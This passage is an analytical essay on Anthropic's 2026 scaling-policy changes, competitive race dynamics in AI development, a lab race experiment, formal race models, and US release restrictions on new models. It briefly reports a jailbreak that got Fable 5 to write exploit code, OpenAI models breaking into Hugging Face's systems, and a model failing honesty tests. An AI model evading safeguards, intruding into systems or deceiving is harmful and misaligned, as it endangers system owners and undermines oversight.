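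The gap between the two lists is widest for AI that could automate AI research. Anthropic plans to log all its critical development work and have AI search the logs for security threats and suspicious behaviour by insiders, including the AI systems. The industry recommendation is for companies to make a strong argument that even malicious insiders, up to the chief executive, could not get significant help from the models in causing a catastrophe.

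### Why Anthropic stopped promising to hold back alone

Anthropic's reason is a collective action problem. The total risk from AI depends on several developers, so one company cannot make the world safe just by keeping its own models safe. If a careful company paused while others continued without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research and benefit the public. Anthropic concedes that this situation has not yet arisen but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

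Anthropic's policy on competitors combines marginal risk with competitive matching. Anthropic wants to keep up because falling behind would reduce its influence, which it believes it uses well. It would like everyone to hold back, but thinks that holding back alone could be worse than nobody doing so. These preferences are multi-peaked, like those of Volokh's voters who would rather fund every private school than only the secular ones. Anthropic's reason is a prediction about what its rivals would do, not the voters' dislike of unequal treatment.

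Game theorists call this an assurance game, in which each player would cooperate if it were confident that the others would. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Anthropic has a single rival and assigns a value of 4 to both holding back, 3 to only the rival holding back, 2 to neither holding back, and 0 to only Anthropic holding back. If *p* is the chance that the rival holds back, Anthropic's expected value is 4*p* from holding back and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) from carrying on. Holding back is better only when *p* is above two-thirds.

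If Anthropic valued racing ahead of a restrained rival at 5 instead of 3, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma, and Anthropic would prefer to race however confident it was that its rival would hold back. A company in that position should not promise to match careful competitors, because it would want to break the promise whenever they were careful. Anthropic does make such a promise, which fits a value of 3 better than a value of 5.

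More rivals make cooperation harder to sustain. Suppose one company that doesn't hold back is enough to spoil the result, and each rival independently has a 90% chance of holding back. The chance that they all do is 73% with three rivals and 66% with four. Because 66% is just under two-thirds, adding a fourth rival in this example would lead Anthropic to carry on, even though each rival is very likely to hold back.

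The argument also treats the danger from other developers as external to Anthropic, though the company partly causes it. In Anthropic's account, which Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who reviews AI companies' safety documents, discusses in *Anthropic Risk Report*, competitors train on the outputs of Claude models, use Claude in their own development and pick up Anthropic's research as it spreads, and the company's commercial success draws investment into the field. Mowshowitz adds that companies push harder when they are behind. If that is right, staying at the frontier to keep influence over careless rivals also helps them catch up, and a full assessment would have to weigh the two effects against each other.

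A pause does not always give someone else the lead. Mowshowitz remarks drily that OpenAI's two-week pause in training that summer did not lose the race to China. This is weak evidence, though, because Anthropic is worried about a company that stops until it has solved a hard problem while its rivals keep going.

### The three commitments in Appendix A

After giving up the general promise, Anthropic made three narrower promises that depend on its competitors. They appear in Appendix A of the latest *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026.

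| Scenario | What triggers it | What Anthropic promises | Does it promise to delay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in the lead | It has a "highly capable" model, or is about to, and clear evidence that no competitor soon will | A strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, as needed, while it believes it has a significant lead |
| Competitors have strong safety measures | Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or soon to have one, can make strong arguments that the risk is contained | To reduce risk at least as much as they do, as far as it can tell | Yes, until it can match them |
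| General upleveling | Strong evidence that a competitor uses a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | A significant effort to match or beat it | Not necessarily |

The first two apply only to highly capable models, meaning those that cross Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research. Models cross it if they can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that plausibly include automation. Doubling means two years of progress in one, so if a normal year multiplied a combined measure of computing power and efficiency by 9, a doubled year would multiply it by 81.

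Anthropic cannot know that it is in the lead without knowing what its rivals have not released, which is hard to find out. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported in August that the company had an internal model apparently more powerful than its best public one. A competitor judging Anthropic by its products would have underestimated its position, and Anthropic could make the same mistake about others. The commitment also ends once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead, whatever safeguards its rivals have, so a reckless company could end the delay by catching up.

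In the second scenario, Anthropic promises to delay only if every competitor can show that its models are safe. If one of five could not, Anthropic would have promised no delay, although it might still have to make some effort under the third scenario. The evidence is hard to get even when everyone is careful, because it concerns security and internal monitoring that companies have good reasons to keep secret. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell which scenario applies and will have to use its judgement. It hopes other developers will invest in showing outsiders how careful they are.

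General upleveling is the only one of the three that does not need a highly capable model, and it requires evidence about one safeguard instead of a competitor's whole record. OpenAI's expanded monitoring could qualify, but Anthropic would first have to find it significantly better than its own monitoring and similarly affordable. General upleveling spreads restrictions from one company to another, which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls a "Race to the Top" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). However, the cost condition excludes expensive safeguards, the ones competition is most likely to discourage.

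Anthropic can also delay when no scenario applies. According to its record of changes to the policy, Anthropic (2026) rewrote the text in April to make clear that it remains free to pause in any circumstances. In Appendix A, it says it would "strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer, but does not commit to it.

### Whether the threshold has been reached

Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, traced how Anthropic's statements about the threshold changed across three versions of the prospectus for its stock market listing. On 2 November the company wrote that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. On 10 November it wrote that it had done so, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, and that it was still evaluating the implications.

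That does not settle whether Appendix A applies. The policy defines "highly capable" as a property of a model. In the safety report for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day before the filing, Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that the model had not met the threshold. Anthropic could therefore say that it has crossed the threshold as a company without yet having a model that meets the definition. But the first scenario also covers a model it will "imminently develop", and a finding based on future models suggests that one may be coming. Anthropic would still need clear evidence of a lead.

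METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, had access to a private version of Anthropic's August risk report and extensive other unpublished data. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner reports that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times from Anthropic's figures, just under the threshold of 2, and that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it. If METR could not be sure about Anthropic with that much access, Anthropic is unlikely to get "clear evidence" about a competitor from outside.

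### Strict by default or modest by default

According to Williams and Freund, the main change is Anthropic's starting point. Under the old policy, Anthropic started with demanding safeguards and could lower them if competitors did not adopt similar ones. Now it starts with more modest safeguards and adopts stronger ones if its competitors do or if it has a clear lead. Both policies depend on what competitors do, but they lead to different results when Anthropic knows little about its competitors.

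| What Anthropic knows about rivals near the threshold | Second version (2024) | Third version (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| All have strong safeguards | Strict rules apply | Must match them, delaying if necessary |
| At least one does not | May loosen its rules | No promised delay |
| Too little to tell | Strict rules apply | No promised delay |
| There are no such rivals | Strict rules apply | Must show that risk is contained, delaying if necessary |

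The third row matters most because it probably describes the usual situation. Under the second version, Anthropic could relax only if it had evidence that a rival was careless, whereas now it has to do more only if it has evidence that rivals are careful or far behind. OpenAI's clause still works like Anthropic's second version.

The table makes the old policy look firmer than it may have been in practice. Anthropic could always revise the policy, and a company under pressure could have read "on track to imminently pass" generously. Williams and Freund also note that Anthropic has not weakened any protection already in place. It gave up promises about future models, and it had never defined some of those promises in detail.

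### The approval rule for marginal risk

The third version of the policy makes it harder for Anthropic to excuse a dangerous model by pointing to its competitors. Every three to six months, the company has to publish a Risk Report covering its public models and some internal ones. In the report, it must acknowledge when a model poses significant absolute risk, even if the model adds little to the danger from other companies' systems.

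Anthropic may find that AI systems like its own pose a high absolute risk across the industry, but go ahead partly because its share of that risk is small. If so, it must also describe how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', explain how the comparison affected its decision, state the benefits of continuing, and report what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

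The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, normally approve a Risk Report. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body that can also request outside reviews. If marginal risk "plays a major role" in a decision to go ahead, both the board and the Trust must approve the report. OpenAI has no equivalent rule for its ordinary safeguard reviews.

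How often the rule applies depends on the people it is meant to constrain. The policy does not define what counts as a major role, and it has the Responsible Scaling Officer interpret unclear terms. The extra disclosures begin only after Anthropic has called the industry's risk high, so a company that wanted to avoid them would have a reason to call the risk moderate.

Anthropic did not need the argument in February 2026. Its *Risk Report* (2026), the first under the new policy, rated the risk from automated research as very low, the risks from sabotage by AI models and from known types of chemical and biological weapons as very low but not negligible, and the risk from novel types of these weapons as low with substantial uncertainty. The report used an unusual definition of absolute risk: the level the world would face if all developers had models and practices like Anthropic's. This is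 a useful test because a company cannot pass it by being one small contributor among many.

Anthropic probably did not invoke the rule in the August report either. Axios reported that the company still considered the most serious risks low, although it had raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low" after several cybersecurity incidents. Mowshowitz welcomed the report's coverage of both absolute and marginal risk.

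Competitors can still affect Anthropic's reasoning through its cost-benefit test. In February, Anthropic concluded that its work passed this test because continuing kept the company in a position to do potentially beneficial things. By Mowshowitz's account, it reached the same conclusion in August, citing benefits that included its safeguards, its support for some safety laws and its publication of risk information. The value of having a careful company at the frontier depends heavily on who would be there instead, so Anthropic is comparing itself with its rivals when it counts this as a benefit. Even so, the board and the Trust don't have to approve the report unless marginal risk also plays a major role. Mowshowitz sees some merit in the case but points out that Anthropic cannot judge it objectively.

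### Arguments about dropping the pause

Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first, mainly because it dropped the promise to pause, but they came to view it more favourably as they studied it. They think the old promise gave Anthropic a stronger reason not to release a dangerous model, because breaking it would have drawn scrutiny from the public and possibly from regulators. An actual pause would also have been a convincing warning. A Risk Report in which Anthropic admits to unacceptable risk and then justifies going ahead is unlikely to alarm people as much. They worry less about this than some critics do, partly because they had never expected Anthropic to pause.

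They also criticise Anthropic for letting people believe that the promise was firmer than it was. They argue that after removing it, the company could have made more promises that don't depend on anyone else, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before releasing models above a certain capability level. They also point out that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. Outside review of a Risk Report is mandatory only if the report covers a highly capable model and leaves out a great deal, or if the Trust asks for it.

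In the end they prefer the new policy because they consider it the most honest of Anthropic's three options. Anthropic could have kept the promise and honoured it, which it believed would have meant falling behind. It could have kept the promise and used the exception, which would have tempted it to describe its marginal risk as small even when it wasn't. Or it could drop the promise, explain why and publish more about its risks, which is the option it chose.

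Anthropic could instead have kept strict safeguards as the default and attached its new disclosure and approval rules to the old exception. It would then have had to state the absolute risk and persuade two oversight bodies before relaxing any safeguards. The company would still have been tempted to understate marginal risk, but more people could have resisted that temptation, and the standard would not have dropped when Anthropic lacked information about its rivals.

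Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, acknowledges that its biggest change was moving away from the implied promise to pause. Williams and Freund report that he defends the change partly by stressing how much effort the existing protections took and claiming that RAND's highest security level is not currently possible. A promise to reach that level alone could have amounted to a promise to stop.

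Anthropic's other defence is that the old rules discouraged candour. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger very costly safeguards or a pause, so the company had a reason not to declare it. Similarly, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky thinks the Risk Reports are more likely to be honest and complete because no finding in them automatically blocks a release. Mowshowitz accepts the point but thinks people must then rely on whatever else is supposed to stop a bad release.

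Later events give the candour argument some support. In August, Anthropic disclosed a series of its own safety failures, and Mowshowitz, who had been sceptical of the reports, decided they were worth having. In November, Anthropic announced that it had met the automated-research threshold, based on a forecast rather than a model that plainly crossed it. Under the old rules, admitting this would have had serious consequences for the company. But the announcement appeared in a prospectus, where companies have legal reasons to disclose risks, and Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom.

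Mowshowitz complains more broadly that companies adjust their thresholds when these become inconvenient. He takes such policies seriously but no longer literally. If a model crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless, he expects the company to move the threshold or find a way around it. He would like companies to honour a threshold even when they think the case shouldn't count, and to make real sacrifices to do so.

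Anthropic has redefined its automated-research threshold twice since February. In April it specified that AI progress itself had to double, which ruled out a reading where doubling researchers' productivity would have been enough. In July it excluded cases where progress is much faster than it would be without AI tools but the overall pace is steady or slowing. It explained, sensibly, that the threshold is meant to catch the start of runaway improvement. Still, both changes made the threshold harder to meet, and the two commitments to delay in Appendix A take effect at that threshold.

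If only collective action can solve the problem, Anthropic should be pressing for rules that bind everyone. Karnofsky answers that sufficient regulation "isn't looking likely". Williams and Freund recognise the political difficulty but thought in March that the company was doing less than its own argument called for. That criticism is somewhat weaker now that Amodei has proposed legislation that includes limits on the pace of frontier development.

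### Whether other companies will cite the change

Williams and Freund also worry that other companies will use the update as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without publishing more in return. Many of these companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's. A company that wants to drop a promise to pause can now tell its employees or a regulator that even Anthropic, with its reputation for caution, found such a promise unworkable. This would be a parity claim about promises, and it could persuade people who have no stake in the company's sales.

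They were making a prediction and named no company that had already done this. Google DeepMind made its commitments depend on other developers in February 2025, and OpenAI added its clause that April. These changes look similar but came too early to be examples. OpenAI's clause did follow the broader exception in Anthropic's second version, but both companies faced the same competitors, so the order of events is weak evidence of influence.

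OpenAI has mostly moved in the opposite direction from Anthropic since February 2026, with its governance framework in May and its pause in training in August. Other companies could follow Anthropic without mentioning it, by leaving a strict promise out of their next revision. There would then be no citation to distinguish Anthropic's influence from the commercial pressure they all share.

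## A laboratory race in which players copied each other's risks

Copying between rivals is easier to study in a laboratory, where researchers set the payoffs and record every move. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired strangers online and asked each to run a company in a race for "technological supremacy".

In every round, both players chose between Safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5. Unsafe development also brought higher immediate earnings. Two Safe players earned 1 unit each and two Unsafe players earned 2 each. If only one player chose Unsafe, that player earned 2.4 and the Safe player earned 0.6. Players could see each other's last choice, earnings, risk and progress. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each round from the fifth on had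 a 20% chance of being the last, so the expected length was nine rounds.

The player who had gone further won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of the winner's moves that were Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Under the 60% maximum, a winner who had played Unsafe in six of nine rounds had a 40% chance of losing everything. Losers faced no setback and kept their small earnings.

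The table shows the average earnings of a player who makes the same choice in every round, against a rival who also never changes.

| Player's choice | Rival's choice | 10% maximum risk | 60% maximum risk | 90% maximum risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Unsafe | Safe | 109.4 | 48.6 | 12.2 |
| Safe | Unsafe | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | 61.2 | 27.2 | 6.8 |

When the maximum risk is 10%, Unsafe earns more whatever the rival does. At 60% and 90%, matching the rival's choice earns more, as in the assurance game that fits Anthropic's reasoning, so a player who cares only about money has a reason to copy the rival. Real players could also mix Safe and Unsafe moves. Against a rival who always plays Safe, a single Unsafe move in nine rounds wins the whole prize, and under the 60% maximum it raises average earnings from 59 to about 103.

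### Two predictions that failed

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main predictions, which were that players would choose Safe more often under the 90% maximum than under the 60% maximum, and that a player's general taste for risk would predict Unsafe choices. To measure that taste, they had each player pick one of six gambles, ranging from a sure 28 units to a coin toss between 2 and 70.

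The data supported neither prediction. Players chose Unsafe about 56% of the time under both maximums, and their choice of gamble did not significantly predict how they played.

Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10% treatment later, after seeing that many players opened with Unsafe and then reacted to their opponents. Players in this group chose Unsafe 64% of the time, significantly more often than players in the other two groups. But 69% of them were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% group. The difference in Unsafe choices is no longer significant in regressions that control for nationality and other personal characteristics, so some of it may come from who took part.

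### Copying the opponent

The findings that gave the paper its title came from exploratory tests, which Fernández Domingos and Han had not committed to beforehand. The main regressions cover 2,888 decisions by 338 participants, from the second round onward.

Players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their opponent had just done so. For players whose own last move was Safe, the coefficient in the fullest regression is 0.607, which means that an opponent's Unsafe move multiplied their odds of switching to Unsafe by about 1.8. A player who would otherwise switch half the time would switch about 65% of the time.

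The supplement reports a weaker estimate from a model that Fernández Domingos and Han had registered in advance, mainly to test risk preferences. The coefficient for the opponent's last move is 0.28, or odds about 1.3 times as high, and its p-value of 0.057 narrowly misses the usual threshold for significance. This model allows each pair to have its own general tendency toward Unsafe play, so part of the larger estimate may come from two players who were both inclined to take risks and weren't reacting to each other. Fernández Domingos and Han warn against reading the main regressions as cause and effect, because each move depends on the whole history of the race.

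The evidence on falling behind is more fragile. After a round in which both had played Safe, a player who was one step behind had odds of choosing Unsafe about 1.3 times higher than a player who was level. That result is only just significant (p = 0.048), and not if the regression leaves out the player's first move. The effect also depends on the player's last move. Among players who had just played Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the coefficients imply that those who were ahead were slightly more likely to play Unsafe again. The paper's title emphasizes falling behind, but the regressions provide stronger support for copying the opponent.

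### Four simple strategies

Fernández Domingos and Han then asked which strategies would survive if players imitated whoever earned more. They simulated a population of 100 players using four strategies. Two of them, Always Safe and Always Unsafe, never change their move. The other two copy the opponent's last move, but one opens with Safe and the other with Unsafe. Players meet, compare earnings and tend to adopt the more successful strategy, though occasionally a player switches at random.

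When imitation depends strongly on earnings, Always Unsafe dominates when the maximum risk is 10%, the copier that opens with Unsafe dominates at 60%, and the copier that opens with Safe dominates at 90%. Always Safe never does well, because a rival can overtake it with one Unsafe move and then play Safe for the rest of the race.

The Safe-opening copier does well at 90% because the rules, oddly, spare the loser from the setback. Against an Unsafe opponent, the copier falls half a step behind in the first round and stays there, so it loses the prize but earns 16.6 units on average, compared with 6.8 for an Unsafe player who ties. Companies that share the danger of an AI disaster could not escape it by losing the race.

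The simulation matches the experiment best when imitation depends only weakly on earnings and random switching is common. With those settings, a player who sees another strategy earning 50 units more adopts it 62% of the time, not much more than the 50% expected by chance. The model shows that copying can persist in a race like this, but with so much noise, it is weak evidence that people used these four strategies.

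### Matching without a claim to equal treatment

The experiment captures only one of the three grounds for a parity claim, competitive matching. Players needed no permission to play Unsafe, so they had no one to persuade that the rules should be equal. They also could not argue from marginal risk, because a player's Unsafe moves endangered only that player's own winnings. The experiment had no regulator or bystander who might have changed sides after the first Unsafe move, as the group 2 voters do in Volokh's voucher example.

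A feeling of unfairness could still have influenced some players. Someone who copied a rival's shortcut out of resentment would look the same in the data as someone who copied it to win the prize. Fernández Domingos and Han asked players afterwards why they had chosen Safe or Unsafe, but the dataset they plan to release leaves out the written answers.

Every player also had a rival, so the experiment shows only how people behaved in a race against a stranger for a few pounds. Without a comparison group of people developing alone, it cannot show how much of the Unsafe play was due to competition.

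A different experiment could separate matching from a demand for equal treatment. Suppose Unsafe development requires a permit from a third participant, the inspector, who earns a flat wage. Each setback takes a fixed sum from a charity. In a random half of the groups, the first developer starts with a permit, and in the other half neither developer has one. The second developer can then pay a small fee to ask the inspector for a permit. Some pairs compete for one prize, while others have separate targets and prizes, so one developer's speed doesn't reduce the other's winnings.

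With invented results, the share of second developers who ask for a permit might look like this.

| | First developer has no permit | First developer has a permit | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prizes | 30% | 40% | 10 points |
| One shared prize | 35% | 70% | 35 points |

The 10 points would measure the wish for equal treatment, because the other developer's permit does no commercial damage when the prizes are separate. The remaining 25 points would measure competitive matching, unless competition also makes unequal treatment more annoying. The 10-point figure might be too low, since people may not resent a permit they know was handed out by chance.

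The inspector's decisions would be better evidence of equality slopes than the developers' requests, because she gains nothing from either company's success and a second permit adds as much danger to the charity as the first. If she approves the second developer more often when the first already has a permit, even with separate prizes, the most likely reason is that she wants to treat them equally. Researchers could also let the second developer pay to have the first permit revoked, to see who would accept levelling down.

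### What formal models add

Economists and philosophers had studied such races mathematically for years before this experiment. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents an early and influential model in which *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and the chance of disaster is 1 minus the winner's safety. The enmity *e* is 0 if teams don't mind who succeeds and 1 if a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

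If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, each chooses a safety level of *μ*/(*en*), capped at 1, which is full safety. With *μ* and *e* both equal to 1, two teams choose a safety level of one half, so the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%. If the two teams halve their enmity, they choose full safety.

The race is more dangerous when the teams know each other's capabilities. For two teams with full enmity, this knowledge raises the chance of disaster in the same example from 50% to 67%. The leader cuts its safety just enough that the second team no longer gains by competing, and it has to cut more when the second team is close. The danger therefore comes from a leader with a close rival, whereas the experiment's title attributes it to the player who has fallen behind.

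Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could reach this outcome gradually, with each reducing its precautions a little in response to the others. That is competitive matching, but their model calculates only the end point, not the steps leading to it.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a race between two firms that choose how fast to develop at every moment. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed *g*, a fraction of the firms' top speed. Whenever the more advanced firm is ahead of safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. Each firm cares only about its own profit, which grows at rate *α* with its own capability and shrinks at rate *β* with its rival's.

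If both firms slow to the pace of safety, each loses (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) in profit growth, because it gives up some of its own progress but is hurt less by its rival's. A firm that slows alone loses more, (1 − *g*)*α*. The firms' behaviour depends on how these losses compare with the effective hazard, a single measure of the danger of racing. With *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *g* = ½, the two losses are 0.5 and 1. If the hazard is below 0.5, the firms race. If it is above 1, racing regardless of the rival is no longer an equilibrium, but pacing is. In between, either can be an equilibrium, because each firm's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

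In this middle range, firms can match each other's restraint as well as risk. Fudenberg and Koh give an example with a hazard of 0.9, in which one firm has a small lead. If the leader slows down while its rival keeps racing, the leader ends up slightly worse off than if it had raced from the start. But if the rival slows down after catching up, both can stay at the safe pace permanently.

Fudenberg and Koh reach the opposite conclusion from Armstrong and colleagues about information. If firms can hide new models for a while, a firm that breaks the agreed pace can build a lead before its rival responds. With *g* = ½, six hidden months give it a lead worth three months of development at full speed. The results differ because teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model choose their safety only once, so learning about rivals can't help them enforce restraint. When firms can keep reacting, a breach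 is less profitable if rivals can see it. AI companies release models repeatedly, so Fudenberg and Koh's assumption fits them better, which is a reason to let outside evaluators track what companies have not yet released.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to estimate the size of the racing effect. Three labs compete for a commercial prize that the first to arrive is most likely to win, and a catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three. Each lab chooses a fixed share of its computing power for research into more capable models. In the main calculation, racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If the labs instead follow a common rule that maximises their joint value, they take 69 months and the chance of catastrophe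 falls to 6%.

Those figures depend heavily on Gan's assumptions. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. Gan also assumes that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability research, and sets the strength of competition to produce that figure, so we can't learn from the model whether competition pushes labs that hard. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead, the common rule still lowers it to about 4%, but the gap between racing and the rule shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21.

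If one lab cuts its research to the level of the common rule, the other two reduce theirs only from 50% to 35% of computing power, because they are still competing with each other. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, a drop 27% as large as the rule would bring if it bound all three labs. If one lab slows only slightly, its rivals also slow down when the prize is large compared with what each lab would keep without winning, and speed up when it is small. In Gan's main calculation the two effects cancel exactly, so rivals don't respond to a slight slowdown.

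In all of these models, one party can affect another's safety choices even though no party claims equal treatment. The models support the sceptic's point that competition alone can explain a great deal of copying. Testing whether competition explains what AI companies do requires evidence from the companies themselves.

### Do companies react to each other's releases?

The best-known evidence is a Financial Times report from April 2025. According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, the newspaper found that GPT-4 had six months of testing, while testers of o3, a later and more powerful OpenAI model, had only days. Sources said OpenAI wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) reports that the newspaper spoke to eight people familiar with the matter. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests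 in ‘reckless’ AI push* quotes one current tester calling the shorter schedule "reckless". All three articles draw on the same investigation, so they don't confirm one another.

The report is fairly strong evidence that OpenAI shortened its testing, because several insiders described the change and the company defended its speed. It is weaker evidence of why. The sources described general pressure from rivals, but OpenAI pointed to automated tests, which would shorten the work even without competitors, and Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said it had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Nobody in these accounts says that OpenAI cut a planned test short because a particular competitor had released something.

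In July 2026, some outside testers made a similar complaint, saying that they now had days instead of weeks before a release, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, attributed the problem to voluntary access, since evaluators have to stay on good terms with the companies that let them in. The complaints suggest that short testing periods were still a problem more than a year later. Axios also described companies racing to market, but it did not connect any shortened test to a rival's launch, so the article does not show that companies were copying one another.

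Writers on AI safety often treat the connection as established. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) lists race dynamics among the pressures on companies to deploy before adequate testing. It reviews existing arguments, so it adds no new measurements to the staff accounts.

Release dates look like a more objective source. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) contains a calendar of 29 frontier releases by Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI, compiled to study how share prices respond. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) measures how often eight leading labs improved their best scores on 24 benchmarks. Researchers could use these records to test whether one company's release makes another's more likely in the following days, but neither study did.

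Such a test would have to allow for coincidence. If a company's rivals together release 24 models a year at random times, there is about a 37% chance that at least one comes out in the week before any given launch, even if no company is reacting to another. Shared causes, such as new chips or government decisions, also hasten or delay releases at different companies. *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026), a July 2026 newsletter, covered new models from three companies. But OpenAI had first limited its model, GPT-5.6, to selected partners at the US government's request, so the date of its public release is weak evidence of what its competitors were doing.

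There is better evidence that developers benefit from releasing early, at least when they adapt open models. *Racing to Release* (2026) reports that on Hugging Face, adapted versions of a model tend to receive fewer "likes" the later they appear, even after allowing for differences in the models' potential. Developers who want recognition therefore have a reason to hurry. But the study measured popularity, not how much testing developers skipped, and hobbyists' desire for likes may be a poor guide to a company's decisions about its most dangerous model.

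Showing that a company reacted to a specific rival would require dated records from inside the company. If it cut its planned testing from six weeks to two within days of a competitor's announcement, and no new testing tools explained the change, it would be reasonable to conclude that it was copying the competitor. Emails or meeting notes that gave the announcement as the reason would strengthen that conclusion.

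Competitive pressure also has limits. In September 2026, OpenAI called off the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed safety and alignment tests, including tests of honesty (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*). A simple rule that companies always match their rivals would not predict this decision in a crowded market. But OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face's systems only months earlier, so another failure would have been unusually damaging.

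## The US release restrictions of June and July 2026

In June 2026 the US government restricted the newest models from Anthropic and then from OpenAI. By 9 July both companies' main models were on general release again. Unlike the players in the laboratory race, these companies faced an authority that could restrict their releases, so each could ask it for whatever the other had received.

| Date | Anthropic | OpenAI |
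|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners | |
| 12 June | Takes both offline after an order from the Commerce Department | |
| 22 June | | Updates GPT-5.5-Cyber, a cybersecurity model |
| 26 June | Gets permission to restore Mythos 5 to listed organisations | Releases GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies |
| 30 June | Commerce lifts its controls on both models | |
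| 1 July | Brings Fable 5 back worldwide | |
| 7 July | | Announces a general release after reported approval |
| 9 July | | Releases GPT-5.6 broadly |

### An order for Anthropic, a request for OpenAI

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Mythos has fewer safeguards. Anthropic built Fable for general use and gave Mythos only to vetted partners who defend computer systems. Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way of prompting Fable that got past some of its safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they got Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

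When the government learned of this, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including those on its own staff. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone. The order arrived by letter at 5:21 pm in Washington. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) recorded in *13th June 2026* that his script, which was testing the service every minute, lost access at 9:59 pm.

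This was formally an "is informed" letter, though some news reports called it a directive from President Trump. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* describes such a letter as a way for Commerce to notify one company, in confidence, that it now needs a licence to export something. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, notes that the government had never used export controls to restrict access to an AI model before.

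On 26 June, the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to organisations on an attached list but kept its restrictions on Fable. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Mythos 5 was the more dangerous model but returned first, probably because the government could control who used it.

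Four days later Lutnick lifted the licence requirement for both models. The Next Web reported in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* that Anthropic agreed in exchange to look for and fix security risks, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity to the government. Anthropic had also trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, though it flags harmless coding requests more often than before. After the requirement was lifted, Anthropic continued to coordinate with the government about which other partners could use Mythos.

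Two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science policy, asked OpenAI, but did not order it, to start GPT-5.6 with a small group of customers. Accounts differ on how much control the government had over that group. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI wrote only that it had shared the partners' participation with the government. But its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", as Stan (2026) reported in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release*. In July, when a source said that the administration had given OpenAI a green light for the general release, a White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

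The official was relying on Trump's executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which gave federal agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for models with advanced cyber capabilities. Under the framework, developers could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and could work with the government to choose those partners. The order states that its section on the framework does not authorize mandatory licensing. The framework did not yet exist in June, so officials had to improvise with both companies.

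### Arguments that compared one model with another

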